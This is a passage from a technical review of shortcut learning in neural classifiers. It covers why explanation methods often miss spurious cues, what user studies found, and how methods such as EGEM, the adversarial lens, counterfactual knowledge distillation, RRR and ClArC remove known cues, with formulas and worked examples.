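To test concept activation, Adebayo and colleagues measured how sensitive the bone-age networks were to the planted cues and to six parts of the hand and wrist that a radiologist would check. When they tested for the planted cues, the method detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When they compared only the anatomical concepts, a statistical test could not distinguish spurious networks from normal ones. However, concept scores produced fewer false alarms than heatmaps.

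They also ranked training images by influence, an estimate of how much the error on a test image would change if that training image counted for more. When the test image carried the cue, the top of a spurious network's list contained more training images with the cue. This revealed all three cues, including the blur, but only if someone chose a test image with the cue and noticed what the top training images had in common. A standard quality check on these lists, which counts how many of the top training images share the test image's class, was misleading. Its score improved for the spurious networks, presumably because all the training images with the cue belonged to one class.

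### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers, because the similarity scores do not measure how people interpret the explanations. About half of the participants had trained a model before. All participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and one randomly chosen group received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

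| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated it 3 and the normal model 4, whereas people who saw only predictions rated both models 4. The explanations may therefore have made people somewhat uneasy, but a 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop a deployment.

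### Whether the result still stands

The most direct reply came within a year, when Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity measures have no meaningful baseline. They built an ideal heatmap method for a toy task and a useless one that outputs pure noise. On the comparison for images without the cue, the ideal method scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996, so the measure hardly separates them.

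Their alternative replaces the human auditor with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart using explanations from 70 networks in each, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 in each. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. On drawings of simple flat shapes, the classifier's accuracy was 0.72 to 0.83 with heatmaps, depending on the cue, and 0.80 to 0.89 with influential examples. On rendered 3D shapes, its accuracy with heatmaps was at least 0.98. This held even for images that lacked the cue and came from classes that had never carried it, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those heatmaps to show that the network relied on the cue.

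This shows that explanations can contain information about an unseen cue. But it does not give an auditor a way to find one, because the classifier was trained on 70 networks with the same cue. The cue was unknown only in that nobody pointed it out in the test images.

Other studies of human users mostly agree with Adebayo and colleagues. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, found that heatmaps did not significantly improve people's ability to choose the better model, even when the heatmaps were artificial and designed to give away the answer. The heatmaps did help people describe the models more accurately. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, asked 240 people which attributes a model was using. People who saw only inputs beside the model's predictions did better than those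 with concept explanations, and about as well as those with counterfactuals. Explanations did succeed in an earlier experiment, where they lowered people's trust in a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, but *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) points out that this bias was simple and obvious.

Newer technical results are more encouraging. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes an emotion classifier trained on speech with planted coughs. Explanations of its predictions located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the paper claims that they would have revealed the problem to a developer unaware of it. That is plausible for a cough, which anyone can hear. But the explained clips contained the coughs, and a classifier trained without the planted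 coughs also gave them some importance.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) comes closer to detecting an unnamed cue. Its method measures how much a prediction depends on an image, on the accompanying text and on their interaction, then flags predictions whose balance is unusual compared with a reference population. A planted marker on images of digits raised the image's average share from 39.6% to 74.9%. The method separated shortcut-driven predictions from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.987 on the digits and 1.000 on a medical dataset. It can detect a cue that nobody has named in advance, but only if the cue shifts the balance between image and text. It would probably miss a network that judged slides by colour instead of tissue, since both are part of the image.

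On this evidence, people who don't already suspect a shortcut seldom find it by reading explanations one at a time, especially when the cue is absent from the inputs or hard to see. Adebayo and colleagues did not test SpRAy or any other clustering of heatmaps, so their result is not evidence against searching a whole dataset that contains the cue.

### How a cue escapes notice

A heatmap shows where a classifier finds its evidence but not which property of that region it uses, so it can't separate slide colour from tissue. Some cues also can't be recognised by eye. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images where experts could not perceive it, and Alzheimer's classifiers exploited sex and race in brain scans. A correct heatmap of such a classifier would highlight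 brain tissue, so a radiologist would have no reason to object.

Attribution can also miss a model's sensitivity to rescaling or moving the object, as Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. Suppose hospital B's scanner magnifies its slides slightly more than hospital A's, and the network judges by the apparent size of the cells. The heatmap will mark the cells, which is where a pathologist would want the network to look, so it won't reveal the shortcut. For the network that told stars from moons by their position, heatmaps would also tend to mark the stars and moons.

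Bender and colleagues point out that attribution also can't highlight a feature that is absent. If every patient with a collapsed lung in the training X-rays has a chest drain, a network can learn to treat the lack of a drain as evidence of a healthy lung. The X-ray of an untreated patient, whom the hospital most needs to catch, then has no drain for the attribution map to mark.

Concept methods fail differently, because they test only the concepts an auditor chooses. An auditor who tests a bone-age network for wrists and finger joints learns nothing about hospital tags. Automatic concept discovery might find the concepts an auditor leaves out. One such method cuts images into segments and treats recurring segments as concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues ran its segmentation step on their images, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the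 blur.

Finally, the images the auditor inspects may not contain the cue. A small sample can easily miss a rare cue, as with the copyright tags on the horse pictures. But a larger sample won't help if the auditor's own data never contain the cue. For example, a clinic that doesn't use coloured plasters won't find one in its own pictures.

### When the user and the explanation agree

*Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) builds its argument on that last case. A company downloads a model that someone else trained on horse photographs with copyright tags, and checks it on its own small collection, which has no tags. The model classifies these images correctly, the heatmaps fall on the horses, and an expert approves. Once deployed, the model labels a tagged picture of a cat as a horse. The explanations were accurate and the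 expert made no mistake, but the check had covered only images without tags.

*ExSum* (2022) argues that people invariably draw general conclusions about a model from explanations of single inputs. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) found that readers partly project their own reasoning onto the model, and that irrelevant properties such as word length change how important a highlighted word seems to them. An expert who sees a heatmap highlight a horse may therefore assume that the model recognises horses the way the expert does.

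### Pruning what the approved images did not use

Linhardt and colleagues respond by weakening whatever the approved images did not need, without trying to identify the cue. They call this explanation-guided exposure minimisation (EGEM). It changes a network's weights to meet two competing aims, which are to keep the explanations of the approved images as they were and to make the network less responsive to everything else. With some simplifying assumptions, the best compromise is to multiply each neuron's activation by a fixed factor

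c_i = E[a_i²] / (E[a_i²] + λ),

where a_i is the activation of neuron i, E is the average over the approved images, and λ sets the strength of the pruning.

With λ = 1, a neuron that responds to horses and has a mean squared activation of 9 on the approved images gets a factor of 0.9, so it stays almost intact. A neuron that responds only to copyright tags has an activation of 0 on those images, so its factor is 0 and the network stops reacting to tags. A third neuron might respond to horses seen from behind, which are rare in the collection. If its mean squared activation is 0.25, its factor is 0.2, and the network loses most of a valid feature.

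The explanations themselves have dropped out of this formula. They matter only because a person uses them to decide which images to approve.

The same neuron often responds to both the cue and features the task needs. Suppose two neurons always rise and fall together on the approved images, but a tag raises one and lowers the other. EGEM keeps both neurons because both are active, so the tag still affects the output. A variant, PCA-EGEM, first finds the directions in which activations vary across the approved images, then prunes along those directions instead of pruning individual neurons. In this example, it keeps the sum of the two activations because the sum varies. Their difference never varies, so PCA-EGEM multiplies it by 0 and removes the tag's effect.

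Linhardt and colleagues tested this by refining each image classifier with up to 700 clean images per class, then comparing its accuracy on clean test images with its accuracy when every test image carried the cue. On handwritten digits with a small mark in the corner, the original network lost about 30% of its accuracy when every image had the mark. EGEM and PCA-EGEM closed this gap almost completely. On skin lesions with plasters, PCA-EGEM was the only method to improve accuracy on images with the cue by more than ten percentage points, and it kept its accuracy on clean images, though some sensitivity to the plasters remained. Ordinary retraining on the clean images left the problem virtually unchanged, so removing a cue from the training images does not readily stop a network from relying on it.

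The clearest figures come from film reviews. Linhardt and colleagues added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion." to a quarter of the positive training reviews. When they added it to every test review, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 50%, which is chance. After they applied PCA-EGEM, accuracy was 88.8% with the sentence and 90.1% without it. The network splits "unrefined" into pieces, one of which is "fine", and had learned to rely on that piece. Without the word "unrefined", the sentence did not become a shortcut.

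The method therefore lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.3 points there, and this loss is generally hard to control. A developer has no images with the cue, so they cannot measure how much protection a given λ provides. Linhardt and colleagues suggest using the strongest pruning that lowers accuracy on clean validation data by no more than 1 to 5%. For mountain bikes, the cue was a grey border that had only a small effect, and no refinement improved accuracy on the marked images. Pruning a blond-hair classifier made it less likely to miss blond people who were men or wore neckties, but more likely to miss those who wore hats or appeared in blurred photographs. Hair is hard to see in those images, and the network had relied on weaker clues.

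EGEM also depends on users approving only clean images. In most of these experiments, the researchers made sure that the approved images were clean, so the results show what pruning does after a correct approval but do not measure how often people approve correctly. If every approved slide carries a compression trace, the neurons that respond to it are active and the formula protects them from pruning. EGEM is therefore a poor remedy for pipeline artefacts that users have not noticed in their own data.

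### Ranking and confirming suspects

Explanations are more useful to an auditor who already suspects a shortcut, as their critics acknowledge. Adebayo and colleagues advise an auditor who suspects a visible cue to compute heatmaps on images that contain it, for the class it is supposed to favour. Similarly, when the auditor looks for influential training images, the test image must contain the cue. With a concept method, the auditor tests the cue itself as a concept against that class. Auditors working with text also need to choose their method carefully. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) cites evidence that attribution methods vary in how well they find different types of shortcut and are highly sensitive to their settings.

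Explanations can also lead people to suspect a shortcut, if they summarise a whole class and show the likely cues. *DEXTER* (2025), which explains classifiers with generated images and text, shows that none of the five most important features for one network's "dog sled" class included a sled. A person can see that something is wrong there without having guessed the cue beforehand.

Language models can do some of the sorting. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes agents that audit a classifier for collapsed lungs. For each of many internal features, an agent sees the five X-rays that activate it most and scores the feature from 0 (clear evidence of the disease) to 10 (clearly spurious). This could save a radiologist a lot of time. However, the agents' instructions state that every patient with a collapsed lung in the training data has a chest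 drain, so the agents are tracing a known shortcut through the network.

### When no suspect emerges

An auditor who finds no cues in the explanations can still test for them by changing the inputs. The spurious score does this without explanations, using a program that adds a candidate cue and counts the changed answers. Pipeline artefacts are easy to test this way, because a developer can recompress, resize or recolour a few hundred slides and see whether the diagnoses change, even with no reason to suspect compression. Images from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training data can expose cues that no one thought to test, though a drop in accuracy there doesn't identify the cause.

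Counterfactuals are another option, and they don't require anyone to name the cue. Bender and colleagues show each counterfactual to a teacher, who may be a human expert, and ask whether the feature that matters has changed. For example, a pathologist who sees the same cells in a different colour can answer "no" without knowing anything about scanners.

If the model has to be deployed anyway, a developer can prune a copy and run it alongside the original. Linhardt and colleagues suggest monitoring the inputs on which the two disagree. Those inputs are worth explaining first, because some may contain the cue that the audit data lacked. In the blond-hair classifier, comparing the two models' heatmaps on new photographs showed that the original had used shirt collars as evidence against blond hair.

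## Removing a known shortcut from the data or the model

Once an audit has identified a cue, the developer can change the training examples, the network, or both. The crudest correction deletes examples, and the gentlest changes only how the network responds to them. The methods differ most in what the developer has to supply. Some need labels for the examples that contain the cue, some need an outline of the cue in each image, and others need a program that can redraw images and an expert to judge the results.

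### Deleting examples

The simplest correction is to delete every training example that carries the cue and train again. Anders and colleagues point out that the deleted examples also contain features the network should learn, so they are needed when the dataset is small. If most examples carry the cue, the developer can keep those and delete the rest, because a cue that is always present can't separate the classes. This works badly for the two-hospital slides, because keeping only hospital A's slides removes the colour difference but leaves 490 healthy slides and ten tumour slides out of 1,000.

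The developer probably also has to train a new network. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) took networks that had already learned a cue and trained them further without the examples that carried the cue, for 70 passes through the data, as long as the original training. On all three datasets, the networks still relied on the cue about as much as before. Group influence, a method that estimates the deleted examples' effect on the network and corrects for it, did no better.

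Deleting every affected example may be unnecessary, because a few of them can do most of the harm. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, showed this by drawing a line through the centre of some CIFAR-10 images in one class. After training, they drew the line on images of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first. To choose which training images got the line, they first trained a network on the unaltered photographs and measured early on how difficult each one was. Their difficulty score is

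‖p − y‖,

where p lists the probabilities that the network gives to each class and y is the correct answer, written as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. In a two-class problem, an image whose correct class gets a probability of 0.9 scores 0.14, and one whose correct class gets only 0.3 scores 0.99.

The network hardly relied on the line when it appeared in the 100 easiest images, but relied on it heavily when it appeared in the 100 hardest. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so having the line in 2% of them was enough. A likely reason is that the network already classifies the easy images correctly from their content, so using the line does little to lower the training error. The error on hard images is large, and using the line is an easy way to reduce it.

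With the pruning method, the developer deletes a small set of the hardest training examples and trains on the rest, without having to identify the cue or the examples that contain it. Mulchandani and Kim designed it for weak cues, such as eyeglasses worn by 10% of the men and none of the women in a set of face photographs. Even this weak cue made a network misclassify many women with glasses. Earlier methods try to infer which examples carry a cue from how quickly the network learns them, but on these photographs that inference failed even when half of the men wore glasses. In the NC State press release *New Technique Overcomes Spurious Correlations Problem in AI*, Kim also recommends pruning to developers whose model performs badly for reasons they don't understand.

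That recommendation needs care when the cue is strong. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Mulchandani and Kim measured difficulty before they added the line, but a real dataset already contains its cues, and a strong cue makes an example look easy. Among the two-hospital slides, the hardest would probably be the 2% on which colour gives the wrong answer. Deleting those would leave the colour rule with no exceptions. Mulchandani and Kim also report state-of-the-art results on strong cues, but with such cues a developer can tell which examples follow the shortcut, and would be wise to look for hard examples only among them. More generally, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found in *DROP* that existing pruning algorithms, which are usually meant to reduce training compute, can produce highly biased classifiers. Group accuracies are worth computing after any pruning, if the group labels exist.

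### Cropping, masking and painting over

Masking a shortcut keeps the training example and removes only some of its pixels. If the shortcut is a copyright tag at the edge of a photograph, cropping is enough. In medical images, the shortcut may lie on top of the evidence, and Pahde and colleagues warn that a mask can then hide something needed for the diagnosis.

Masking a shortcut carelessly can create a new one. If a developer puts a grey box over the tag in every tagged horse picture and leaves the other pictures alone, the box predicts "horse" exactly as well as the tag did. The developer can avoid this by putting boxes at random on pictures from every class, or by painting a plausible background over the tag, provided the painting leaves no trace.

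Outlining a cue by hand in thousands of images takes a long time. Pahde and colleagues automate it with a concept vector for the cue. They multiply each activation in the chosen layer by the matching entry of the vector, then use LRP to trace the result back to the pixels. This gives a heatmap of the cue, which a thresholding rule turns into a mask. They tested the masks on cues they had planted, so they knew the true positions. Middle layers located timestamps best, and earlier layers were better for the black microscope circle. The masks for the circle still overlapped poorly with its true area, because the networks mostly used its border. Blanking out only the border would leave much of the black area in the image, and a retrained network could still learn to use it.

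Masking can also be interactive. In explanatory interactive learning, which Anders and colleagues describe, a person looks at explanations while the network trains and marks the parts that should not matter. The method then adds copies of the affected images to the training set, with noise or another pattern in place of the cue. The copies keep their labels, so the network sees examples of the class without its usual cue.

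### Training a filter against the classifier

Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, train a second network, called a lens, to paint over shortcuts before the image reaches the classifier. The classifier learns to lower its error, while the lens learns to alter the image in ways that raise it. An unrestricted lens would destroy the picture, so they keep the lens small and limit how much of the image it can change. Under these limits, the most efficient way to raise the error is to remove something small and highly predictive, such as a watermark.

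The lens has two parts. An attention network produces a map A, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a replacement network produces new pixels R. The filtered image is

I′ = A · R + (1 − A) · I,

where I is the original. If a pixel has a brightness of 200, the replacement is 100 and A is 0.9, the new brightness is 110. The penalty that restrains the lens is

max(ρ, mean of A) − ρ,

so changing a share of the image up to ρ costs nothing. On CIFAR-10, whose images have 1,024 pixels, Müller and colleagues set ρ to 2.5%, or about 26 pixels.

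Early versions oscillated because the classifier stopped using the cue once the lens had removed it. Training then no longer pushed the lens to remove the cue, so the cue came back. Müller and colleagues fixed this by also training the classifier on the unfiltered images, so that it keeps using the cue and the lens keeps learning to remove it.

Models were trained on images with planted cues, and their accuracy was measured on images without them. Classifying geese and pelicans is a two-class problem, so chance accuracy on that task is 50%.

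| Training images | Accuracy without the lens | Accuracy with the lens |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no planted cue | 75.1% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-10, dot whose colour gives the class | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10, dot whose position gives the class | 41.9% | 69.0% |
| Geese and pelicans, no planted cue | 78.9% | 76.1% |
| Geese and pelicans, logo | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| Geese and pelicans, watermark across the image | 52.4% | 61.0% |

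The lens recoloured a dot when the dot's colour indicated the class, and painted background over it when its position did. It recovered most of the lost accuracy for the dots and the logo, although the logo figure comes from three runs and has a margin of error of 9 points. For the watermark, which covered the whole image, it recovered only about a third of the loss.

A developer can use the lens without knowing which images carry a cue, but the size of the cue matters. On the dots that varied in position, the best ρ was roughly the share of the image that the dot occupied, and much larger values damaged the pictures and lowered accuracy. The method also assumes that cues are smaller and more local than the real evidence, so it is unsuitable for slide colour and could be harmful where the evidence is small, such as a hairline fracture on an X-ray. Müller and colleagues also tried the lens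 on chest X-rays labelled as healthy, COVID-19 or pneumonia. It removed text and markers from the corners, and the classifier's heatmaps moved towards the lungs. This is weaker evidence than the table because they had no X-rays free of such cues on which to measure accuracy.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Instead of taking the cue out, a developer can add examples in which it points the wrong way. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) finds out which examples to add by asking the network what would change its mind. Bender, Anders and colleagues, in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, introduced the method in 2023, and Bender and colleagues developed it further in the 2025 paper on counterexamples discussed earlier. For the two-hospital slides it would work as follows:

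1. Take a training image, such as a pink slide of healthy tissue, and pick a different label as the target, here "tumour".
2. Have a generative model edit the slide until the network answers "tumour". If the network judges by colour, the edited slide will be purple and the cells will look the same.
3. Show both versions to a teacher, who decides whether the edit changed the feature that defines the class. Here it did not, so the edited slide is a false counterfactual.
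4. Give a false counterfactual its original label, in this case "healthy". If the edit had made the cells cancerous, the slide would be a true counterfactual and would get the target label.
5. Add the labelled slides to the training data, retrain the network, and repeat with new counterfactuals.

The two papers differ on which counterfactuals to keep. The 2023 algorithm adds every edited image to the training set with the label from step 4. The 2025 paper describes the same rule in its text, but its pseudocode adds only the false counterfactuals, which are images that the network currently gets wrong. Training on these forces the network to change. Leaving out the true counterfactuals probably makes little difference to removing the shortcut, because the network already gives the teacher's answer on them.

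A counterfactual edit normally stops as soon as the decision flips, but adding an image right at the decision boundary to the training data barely moves that boundary. In the 2023 experiments, Bender and colleagues therefore continued editing until the network was 80% confident in the target label. Editing much further would risk losing the connection with the original image.

#### Why an empty group need not stop it

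If every healthy slide is pink and every tumour slide is purple, reweighting can't help, because there are no purple healthy slides to give more weight to. CFKD makes them from the pink ones, since turning a healthy slide purple changes the network's prediction to tumour. It produces about as many as there are pink healthy slides, with the same variety of tissue. If the dataset instead had ten real purple healthy slides, giving them more weight would still train the network on only ten purple examples of healthy tissue.

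Bender and colleagues found that CFKD still worked on two datasets with complete correlations. In one, the task was to judge the brightness of a small square, but the background brightness also revealed the answer. The other was the smile task with bold and faint watermarks described earlier. The researchers planted both cues, and both vary smoothly. This smooth variation probably helps the generator, which has to draw a combination missing from its own training data if it learned from the same images. Drawing that combination may be harder when the cue is either fully present or absent.

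#### Teachers and generators

The 2023 paper's original problem came from toxicology, where specialists count two kinds of ovarian follicle in rat tissue. A primordial follicle has one ring of granulosa cells and a growing follicle has more. Growing follicles are also usually larger, so size is a good shortcut. Counterfactuals revealed that the network was using size, which heatmaps had not, because they made follicles larger or smaller without changing the rings. After three rounds with a human teacher and 100 counterfactuals each, the edits began to remove granulosa cells instead. Bender and colleagues had no unbiased test images for this case, so the change in the edits is the only evidence that the correction worked.

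A person can't judge thousands of pairs, so the researchers offer several alternatives. One interface clusters the edits, and the expert draws a box around a whole cluster to reject it. A mask-based teacher compares the changed pixels with a mask of the relevant region and rejects edits that fall mostly outside it. Most of the experiments use an oracle, a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. This makes the results reproducible, but a developer who had such data would train on it directly, so these experiments show what CFKD can do with very good feedback. On the square images, human and mask-based teachers also improved the network, while a teacher that answered at random reduced its performance to chance.

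The choice of generator matters just as much. With their preferred generator, SCE, Bender and colleagues raised average group accuracy on the square images from 51.1% to 94.5%. With two of the three alternatives, it stayed at 51.1%. On the two-hospital slides, one alternative changed nothing and the other two made the network worse. Some generators tend to change few pixels and some fail to converge, so they never show the teacher the shortcut that needs correcting.

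A developer also has to decide when to stop. Ordinary validation accuracy can't show whether the shortcut is gone, so CFKD uses feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals made from validation images that the teacher accepts as true. In a 2023 test on faces whose brightness always matched the label, feedback accuracy moved in the same direction as accuracy on unbiased images, while validation accuracy moved in the opposite direction.

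### Right for the Right Reasons

The remaining methods mostly leave the images alone and change the network. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed in 2017, adds a penalty to the training objective whenever the network's output is sensitive to pixels that should not matter. The loss for one image is

L = L_CE + λ Σ_d (M_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)².

L_CE is the ordinary classification error. M_d is 1 if pixel d lies in a region that a person has marked as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, p_k is the predicted probability of class k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is the rate at which the sum of the log probabilities changes with pixel d. If this rate is 3 for a pixel on the watermark, the pixel adds 9λ to the loss, while a pixel on the horse adds nothing because its M_d is 0.

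RRR suits a cue with a clear outline. It leaves the images intact, whereas masking a watermark across a horse's legs would also hide part of the horse. But the penalty covers everything in the marked region, so if the legs matter, the network will learn to respond less to them as well. For slide colour, the marked region would be the entire slide. Pahde and colleagues therefore use RRR only for cues they can locate.

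A low penalty doesn't prove that the network has stopped using the cue. The derivative describes very small changes to a pixel, but removing a watermark is a large change. Anders and colleagues also cite research in which a manipulated model produced arbitrary attribution maps while its predictions stayed the same. They conclude that penalising explanations isn't guaranteed to correct what the model uses. The paste test described earlier would be a sensible check after training.

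### Projecting out the cue's direction

Anders and colleagues developed Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a family of corrections that work on the network's internal representation and can therefore handle cues with no outline. The developer needs a set of examples labelled by whether each carries the cue, and uses them to fit a concept activation vector at a chosen layer.

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) inserts a small calculation after that layer and requires no retraining. Write a for an example's representation, v for the cue's direction, scaled to length 1, and z for a reference point, usually the average representation of examples without the cue. The corrected representation is

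a′ = a − (v · a − v · z) v.

This moves every example along v until its component along v equals that of the reference point. Anything the network encoded along v is then the same for all examples, so the later layers can't use it to tell them apart.

Suppose an example has the two-coordinate representation a = (2, 4), the cue direction is v = (0.6, 0.8) and the reference point is z = (1, 1). The example's position along the cue direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4, and the reference point's is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. P-ClArC removes the difference of 3 by subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) from a, which leaves (0.2, 1.6).

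If the first coordinate carries the real signal, such as how abnormal the cells look, the correction has cut it from 2 to 0.2. This happens because the cue's direction is not at right angles to the signal. If the cue's direction were (0, 1), the result would be (2, 1), with the signal unchanged. The projection also reduces the difference in signal between examples. A slide at (3, 4), which has one more unit of signal, ends up at (0.84, 1.12), so the gap in the first coordinate shrinks from 1 to 0.64.

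Anders and colleagues acknowledge that it is a strong assumption that the network represents everything else at right angles to the cue. Pahde and colleagues call the harm "collateral damage" and describe a reactive version that limits it by applying the projection only to examples that meet a condition, such as the concept vector indicating that the cue is present. This leaves clean slides unchanged, but slides with the cue still lose some of their signal, and the check for the cue will sometimes be wrong.

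The reference point also matters. In a simple two-class example, Anders and colleagues show that using the average of the clean examples in one class leaves the decision boundary too close to that class. Averaging over all examples in the class, with and without the cue, moves the boundary back towards the middle but slightly changes the answers for clean examples.

P-ClArC made networks more accurate on coloured test digits in an experiment on handwritten digits with colour as the planted cue, but it didn't protect them completely. Projecting out a random direction instead did severe damage, so the benefit came from the fitted vector. Anders and colleagues also applied P-ClArC to the mannequin heads in ImageNet's stole class. They added the mannequin vector to the activations for pictures from 100 classes. This lowered the average normalised score of the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48 and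 raised that of "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. P-ClArC brought the scores back to 0.87 and 0.11.

That recovery is less impressive because the test added the same vector that P-ClArC removes, as Anders and colleagues acknowledge. They also compared heatmaps of real pictures before and after the correction. At layer 10, the mannequin heads lost relevance as intended. For the stole pictures with rounded corners, the vector could not separate the corners from the blue stole. The correction at that layer mainly reduced the relevance of the stole, and the corners gained some.

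P-ClArC can also fail when the data don't match its assumptions. In the 2023 CFKD paper, Bender and colleagues found that their implementation of P-ClArC didn't improve the network on faces with smoothly varying cues. They note that the method expects a cue that is either present or absent, occurs in only one class, and is missing from at least one example of that class. The last condition failed when the correlation was complete, because every blond person in their data then had the cue.

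### Adding the cue to every class

Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) instead spreads the cue evenly over all classes, and further training teaches the network to ignore it. If the cue looks the same wherever it appears, the developer can paste it into the images. Anders and colleagues point out that this is easier than removing it, because an opaque watermark destroys the pixels underneath.

When a cue varies, A-ClArC adds it to the representation. The formula is the same as for P-ClArC, except that z is the average of the examples with the cue, so the correction moves other examples towards the cue instead of away from it. During training, A-ClArC applies the correction to a random share of examples (half in the ImageNet experiments). The layers up to the point of correction stay frozen, because otherwise the network could change how it represents the cue and the vector would no longer match.

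The method worked best on the coloured digits. Anders and colleagues coloured a fifth of the examples of one digit and trained a network, then repeated this for each of the ten digits. All the networks were about 99% accurate on similar test data. When every test digit had the colour, the accuracy of some networks fell to 10% because they gave the same answer for every image. Further training with the colour spread over all ten digits restored every network to almost its ordinary accuracy.

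Pasting cues into ImageNet pictures gave mixed results. It clearly helped with the Chinese watermark on cartons and with a pattern of puzzle pieces printed over some photographs in the "jigsaw puzzle" class. When every test picture had the puzzle pattern, the corrected network kept an accuracy of about 50%, while the accuracy of a network given the same extra training without A-ClArC collapsed. Accuracy improved little for the garbage truck watermark, which had hardly affected it before the correction.

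Adding the cue to the representation worked better than pasting, at least against the added vector. The best layer depended on the cue, with the puzzle pattern easiest to unlearn at the input and the mannequin heads at layer 10. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not fall. The correction for a coloured pattern on ocarinas (small flutes) failed. Heatmaps showed that the network still used parts of the pattern, either because the pattern varied too much between pictures or because the example pictures had not defined it well.

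### Penalising sensitivity along the direction

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) applies the idea of RRR to the concept vector. The developer continues training with the loss

L = L_CE + λ (v · ∇_a f(a))²,

where f(a) is the network's output as a function of the representation a, and ∇_a f(a) is its gradient. The dot product is the network's sensitivity to the cue, and the loss pushes it towards zero. The developer supplies labels for the cue but no region masks, so the method can handle slide colour.

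The two-coordinate example shows why RR-ClArC can do less damage than projection. Suppose the network computes its tumour score as a₁ + 0.5a₂, with the real signal in a₁. The gradient is (1, 0.5), and its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is 1, so the network is sensitive to the cue and incurs a penalty of λ. P-ClArC would remove this sensitivity by changing the score to 0.4a₁ − 0.3a₂ plus a constant, which leaves the signal with less than half of its former influence. Under RR-ClArC, the network can learn the score a₁ − 0.75a₂. Adding the cue then leaves the score unchanged, since 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, while a unit increase in a₁ still raises it by 1. Training to reduce classification error favours restoring the signal's influence, whereas a fixed projection makes no such adjustment.

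RR-ClArC still depends on an accurate vector. If v points partly towards the signal because the cue and the signal appeared together in the example images, the penalty will also discourage the network from using the signal. Bender and colleagues did not apply the method to complete correlations, where no class contains examples both with and without the cue to compare. They also mention an extensive search for good settings, which is difficult when a developer has no unbiased data for comparing them. Like RRR, the penalty only controls small changes around the training examples, so a strong cue might still affect the answer.

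### Choosing a method

A developer with cue labels can try P-ClArC first, because it takes little work. If it improves performance on the weakest groups, the cue was doing harm, and a correction that involves retraining is probably worth the effort. If it makes no difference, the vector, the layer or the diagnosis may be wrong. The table compares the methods by what they require.

| Method | What the developer needs | What it changes | When to choose it |
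|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting examples with the cue | Cue labels; a full retraining | The training set | The cue is rare and data are plentiful |
| Pruning the hardest examples | Difficulty scores from early training; a full retraining | The training set | The cue is weak and nobody can tell which examples carry it |
| Cropping, masking or painting over | Region masks | Pixels in the affected images | The cue has a clear outline and doesn't cover the evidence |
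| Adversarial lens | A rough idea of the cue's size | Pixels chosen by the lens | The cue is small and local, and the real evidence is not |
| CFKD | A good image generator; a human teacher or a substitute | The training set, which gains edited images | A group is tiny or empty, or the cue has no outline |
| RRR | Region masks | The network, through further training | The cue has a clear outline and the images should stay intact |
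| P-ClArC | Cue labels | The representation, without retraining | A quick test or repair, if cue and signal are well separated |
| A-ClArC | Cue labels; a way to paste the cue or a concept vector for it | Training images or representations, then the later layers | The cue is easy to add and further training is affordable |
| RR-ClArC | Cue labels; unbiased data or another way to choose λ | The network, through further training | The cue has no outline and projection does too much damage |

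## Correction methods tested on scarce, biased data

Researchers who introduce a correction method usually compare it with only a few others, on datasets they chose themselves. Many also tune it on validation data with plenty of examples from the rare groups, which a hospital with 1,000 slides would not have. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a stricter comparison of five methods, applied to the same biased networks with very little data.

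### Nine test settings

They used five image datasets, each with one cue:

- Squares: is a small square dark or bright? The cue is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling: is the person smiling? The cue is how bold a watermark is.
- Blond: is the person blond? The cue is the person's sex.
- Camelyon17: does the slide show a tumour? The cue is the hospital's colour.
- Follicles: is the follicle primordial or growing? The cue is its size.

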